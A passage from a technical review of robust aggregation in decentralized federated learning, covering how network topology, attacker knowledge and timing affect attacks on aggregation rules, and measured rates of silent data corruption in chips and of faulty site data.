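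Natural differences between people seem to be less of a problem. Fang and colleagues also train a classifier on motion data from 30 smartphone users, with 15 neighbours each. The attack on the trimmed mean raises the error of both the median and the trimmed mean to 17%, compared with 63% and 81% on MNIST. The classifier is also simpler, so the difference isn't due to the data alone. But within MNIST, reducing the concentration of each class from 80% to 50% roughly halves the median's error under the same attack, from 63% to 32%.

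The results also depend on how much weight a client gives its own model. By default, clients in Fang and colleagues' experiments give equal weight to their own model and the aggregate of their neighbours' models. If a client instead treats its own model as one more input to the rule, label-flipping raises the trimmed mean's error to 49% and the median's to 38%, while BALANCE's stays at 9%. The trimmed mean and the median would then move from "handled" to "failed" in the table.

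### Number and position of neighbours

Some rules stop working when a client has very few neighbours. In a ring where each client has two, the median of two values is their average, so random messages raise the median rule's error from 10% to 90%, as they do for plain averaging. BALANCE's error stays between 10% and 12% under every attack on this ring, even though its guarantee probably doesn't apply there, because the four malicious clients split the normal clients into separate groups unless all four are side by side.

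More neighbours don't always help against a crafted attack. When all 20 clients are connected, the attack designed against the trimmed mean raises the median's error to 88%, compared with 63% when each client has ten neighbours. Malicious clients make up about the same share of neighbours in both networks. Possibly, some clients in the sparser network have few malicious neighbours and help the others recover, whereas every honest client in the full network is connected to all four malicious clients.

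Intermittent links are another danger. If each client has a 20% chance of dropping out in any round, the median's error under random messages is 90% instead of 15%. A client with two malicious neighbours out of ten usually hears from a majority of normal ones, but in about one round in 1,500, enough normal neighbours drop out that the malicious ones make up at least half of those left. Over 2,000 rounds, this would happen about once per client, and one such round can ruin a model if the false values are large enough.

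The position of corrupted clients in the network can matter as much as their number. Fang and colleagues generate three random graphs, each with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The graphs differ in the share of links that connect malicious clients to normal ones. The next table gives the error under the attack on the trimmed mean.

| Share of links between malicious and normal clients | Median | Trimmed mean | UBAR | BALANCE |
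|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 41% | 39% | 18% | 10% |
| 22% | 62% | 55% | 18% | 11% |
| 32% | 88% | 87% | 19% | 10% |

If the malicious clients were placed at random, this share would average 34%, because 64 of the 190 possible pairs contain one malicious and one honest client. The first two graphs are therefore unusually favourable to the defender. The graphs may also differ in their total number of links, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement. Under label-flipping, the median's error is 14% or 15% in all three graphs, so placement matters much less for this mild fault.

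### What the attacker knows

Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every client's data, model and aggregation rule. Yet an attack designed for one rule can do more damage to others. The attack meant to make Krum select a false model leaves Krum's error at 10% but raises the trimmed mean's error to 82% and clipping's to 91%. The attack adapted to BALANCE raises BALANCE's error only from 10% to 11% but raises the trimmed mean's to 87%. A rule's low error under an attack designed for it may therefore just mean that the attack is weak.

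A stronger attack on BALANCE seems possible. At the start of training, BALANCE accepts any model whose distance from the client's own model is within 30% of that model's length. If two of ten accepted neighbours are malicious and have a combined weight of 0.1, they can move the client's model by 3% of its length per round. By the end of training, they can still move it by about 1% per round. If they pushed in the same direction for 2,000 rounds, the normal gradients would have to undo a great deal of movement with a learning rate of only 0.0003. The adapted attack makes only minor changes to normal models and seems to use little of the distance BALANCE allows.

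The damage also depends on when the attack runs. The attack designed for the trimmed mean, when used against the median, causes an error of 55% if it runs only in the first half of training, 38% if only in the second half and 63% if throughout. An early attack therefore does lasting harm, even after another 1,000 rounds of normal training.

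## Faults observed in real hardware and real data

Researchers chose the corruptions in all the experiments above. It is hard to check how well these match naturally occurring faults, because there seems to be no published measurement of how often clients become faulty in a deployed decentralized system. The best evidence comes from data centres, whose operators have counted chips that compute incorrectly. There is much less evidence on faulty data.

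### What one flipped bit does

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 fraction bits that set its exact value within that scale. Suppose a client in the regression sends 50 parameters, and a fault flips one bit of a parameter whose value is 0.5. The table shows the result for five of the 32 bits and how two defences would respond. The first defence limits the length of the whole message, which is normally about 3. The second clips the message to within 0.02 of the receiver's own model, the radius calculated earlier for α = 0.01.

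| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes | Limit on the message's length | Clipping around the receiver's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | Misses it | Limits the error |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Catches it | Limits the error |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | Misses it | Limits the error |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | Misses it | Limits the error |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006, a change of 6 × 10⁻⁸ | Misses it | Misses it |

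The last error is too small to matter, and the other misses matter little if the fault happens only once. On a circle of 100 clients, changing one client's 0.5 to −0.5 moves the network's average by 0.01 in that coordinate. This adds 0.0001 to the squared error, and at α = 0.01 the normal gradients reduce the shift by about 1% per round. The same fault in every round would do far more harm. Under plain averaging, however, flipping the highest exponent bit just once is enough to ruin every model.

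Some faults turn an ordinary number into infinity or NaN ("not a number"). Flipping the highest exponent bit does this to any number from 1 up to 2. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so plain averaging spreads it from client to client. On the circle where each client has five neighbours, one NaN would reach all 100 clients within 25 rounds.

Clipping doesn't necessarily stop NaN values. Every comparison with NaN counts as false, so a program that shortens a message only if its distance exceeds the radius would let them through. BALANCE accepts a message only if its distance is below the threshold, so it would reject them. Clients should therefore check for infinity and NaN before they apply any robust rule.

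### How often chips compute wrongly

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines that found hundreds of faulty processors. One core always computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, but got 1.1⁵² right. This error caused software to treat some files as empty and lose them. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few such cores per several thousand machines at Google.

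More recent figures are similar. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 of every million chips at Google cause silent corruption. The rate ranges from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms, and they consider these figures a lower bound because tests miss some faults. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices.

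If each client has one chip and these rates apply to clients, ϱ would be about 0.001 for this kind of fault, compared with 0.1 to 0.4 in most of the experiments above. A network of 100 clients would then have about a 10% chance of containing at least one faulty chip. However, fault rates in phones and sensors may differ considerably from those in data-centre chips, which operators test repeatedly and replace when they fail.

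Faulty chips also fail only intermittently. Mitra and colleagues checked known defective machine-learning chips during training and found a median rate of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. If a training round took a minute, a chip with that rate would make an error in about one round in 65,000, whereas a client with reversed responses is wrong in every round.

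The rate of wrong results varies widely between defective devices. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from ByteDance's training clusters by repeating the computations that had raised an alarm. The share of repetitions that gave a wrong result ranged from a millionth of one percent to 100%.

Zheng and colleagues also found that only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared around a year later. Once a GPU starts making errors, it usually gets worse. A method that tests neighbours only once, such as DRSGD-ByMI, would therefore miss many of these faults even if its test were perfect.

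Silent corruption occurs regularly in large training runs because they use so many chips. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 language model on 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. This count also includes other numerical errors, so it isn't directly comparable to the Llama 3 figure.

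Google's Gemini Team (2025) reports in *Gemini 2.5* that its system repeated about 0.25% of training steps on suspicion of silent corruption, and that 6% of these repeats revealed a genuine hardware fault. That is about one step in 6,700 for a run that used several groups of 8,960 chips. The rate per chip would be thousands of times lower, although errors that raised no suspicion would add to it.

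### What the wrong values look like

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small test programs. Of about 600 million wrong values, 50.7% were zeros, 1% were infinity or NaN, and the rest were other incorrect numbers. Fewer than 40% of this last group had only one flipped bit, and the exponent bits were the least likely to change. A search for infinity and NaN would therefore miss almost all the wrong values, and the huge numbers that a flipped exponent bit can produce should be uncommon. Because the faults were simulated, real defects may occur in different proportions.

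None of the three corruptions in Wu and colleagues' simulations closely resembles this pattern. Model-parameter corruption is similar in that it replaces five of the ten ones in θ0 with zeros, but the client still averages its neighbours' parameters correctly. Near θ0 and with α = 0.01, its message is therefore only 0.02 away from the correct one. A chip that set those five parameters to zero in the message itself would make the message wrong by 2.2, about 100 times as much. Zeros in the gradient would be much less harmful, because they would stop the client from correcting those coordinates but wouldn't pull them towards a wrong value.

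Real faulty machines can also produce small gradient errors. Ma and colleagues trained identical language models on 15 faulty machines and on healthy ones, and copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after each step so that errors couldn't build up. Even on the worst machine, the gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of the true gradient's length, compared with the 200% error that reversing the gradient's sign would cause.

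A check on the gradient's length would almost certainly miss an error of 5.1%. In the regression, such an error could reduce a normal client's weight in aDFL by at most about 7% at λ = 2. But Ma and colleagues found some serious damage when they let the errors build up. In pre-training, the models reached nearly the same loss as the healthy ones but with different parameters. When the researchers adapted an existing model to a question-answering task, a sudden rise in the loss on one machine left the model with zero accuracy. On most other machines, the faults changed the answers no more than reordering the training data would.

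Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, saw a similar range of effects when they injected faults into training. Some faults produced NaN values, some caused brief spikes in the loss or gradient norm, and others permanently changed the parameters. A client that monitors its own training would see the spikes, but aDFL would miss any that fell between two of its weight calculations.

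### Catching a faulty chip

Data centres rely mainly on repeating computations to detect faults. The Gemini Team's system repeats a suspicious step and compares checksums, short codes computed from each chip's intermediate results. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's use of AMD's GPUs, describes a system that takes a vote among the GPUs in one machine and isolates the machine if one GPU disagrees with all the others. Neither method has to assume a minimum error size, because healthy chips should give exactly the same result.

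Clients in federated learning can't compare results this way because each has different, private data. A client could repeat its own gradient step to catch intermittent faults, but a core that always computes 1.1⁵³ as 0 would repeat the error, so the client would need a second device. The client could also run a public test computation with a known answer, but Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, often because a fault appears only with particular data.

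Repeating every step doubles the work, so a client might repeat only those that trigger an alarm. *TrainSDC* (2026) measured how often such alarms detect injected errors in two small language models. The alarms caught 41% to 43% of errors that affected ten values and 78% to 86% of those that affected 100,000, with one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps. A client could use similar alarms before sending its parameters.

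### Faults in a site's data

Measured rates of data faults at the sites of real federated projects are hard to find. *Don't Reach for the Stars* (Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) lists faulty sensors, broken data pipelines, wrong labels and bad image acquisition as causes of faulty updates in peer-to-peer learning. But its simulated clients corrupt the message itself by adding noise to the parameters, reversing their signs or sending random weights. These faults are meant to represent technical failures such as a broken pipeline. Wrong labels and badly acquired images corrupt the data rather than the message.

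The three data corruptions match such errors more closely. A site that codes an outcome the opposite way produces flipped labels, and one that records a different outcome under the same name produces model-parameter corruption. A scanner with the wrong brightness and contrast settings rescales and shifts every image in the same way, much like out-of-distribution features with a single V for the whole client.

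Wrong labels would more often affect only some of a site's records. Suppose a client in the regression has the wrong sign on 5% of its responses. Its gradient bias has a length of 0.3, less than the ordinary noise of 0.7. The wrong responses also add noise, which brings the typical length of the gradient to about 1.3, so aDFL at λ = 2 would give this client about a third of a normal client's weight. The lower weight would help little, because even if 10% of clients had this fault, the fault would add only 0.001 to the squared error of plain averaging, a fifth of the sampling error.

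The same mistake would do more harm if every client made it, for example because all the hospitals used the same faulty labelling software. Every coefficient would then shrink by 10%, giving a squared error of 0.1. Comparing clients could not reveal the problem, because they would all have the same error.

Wrong units can be much worse than any of the three corruptions. Suppose one of the ten relevant features is body weight, and all clients centre their features. If 10% of clients record weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the pooled coefficient falls from 1 to 0.81, giving a squared error of 0.036, about seven times the sampling error. If one client in 100 uses grams, the feature's curvature at that client is a million times the normal value, and the pooled coefficient falls to about 0.001. Training would diverge unless α were below about 0.0002, so someone would probably notice this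 mistake.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation at that client would fix both mistakes, but it could make a normal client look corrupted. If one hospital's patients vary twice as much in weight as another's, the same true relation would give the first hospital a coefficient twice as large after the division. It would be safer for the sites to agree on units and plausible ranges before training, since a body weight of 70,000 kilograms is obviously wrong.

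### How many corrupted clients to expect

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers assume far more malicious clients than an attacker could control in a production system. They consider systems with a server, some with enormous numbers of clients. For example, if a billion phones trained a keyboard model together, corrupting 20% of the clients would mean compromising 200 million phones. Measured rates of faulty chips suggest that accidental faults also affect a much smaller share of clients than researchers assume.

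In a sparse peer-to-peer network, a few corrupted clients can make up most of one client's neighbours. If each client has five neighbours, three corrupted ones are enough, even if they are only 0.03% of a network of 10,000. The overall fraction of corrupted clients is therefore a poor measure of safety when attackers can choose whom they connect to.

This reply is much weaker when corruption is accidental. If one client in 1,000 is corrupted at random and each client has five neighbours, only about one client in 100 million will have a majority of corrupted neighbours. Assigning links at random would give similar protection against a small group of attackers, provided they couldn't influence the assignment or register many false clients.

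The fractions of corrupted clients used in the experiments are quite realistic for small networks. In a group of ten hospitals, a single site with wrong data makes ϱ equal to 0.1. Accidental faults can also cluster, since neighbouring hospitals may buy the same scanner or install the same faulty software update. Calculations that treat each client's fault as independent would then underestimate the chance of a corrupted majority.
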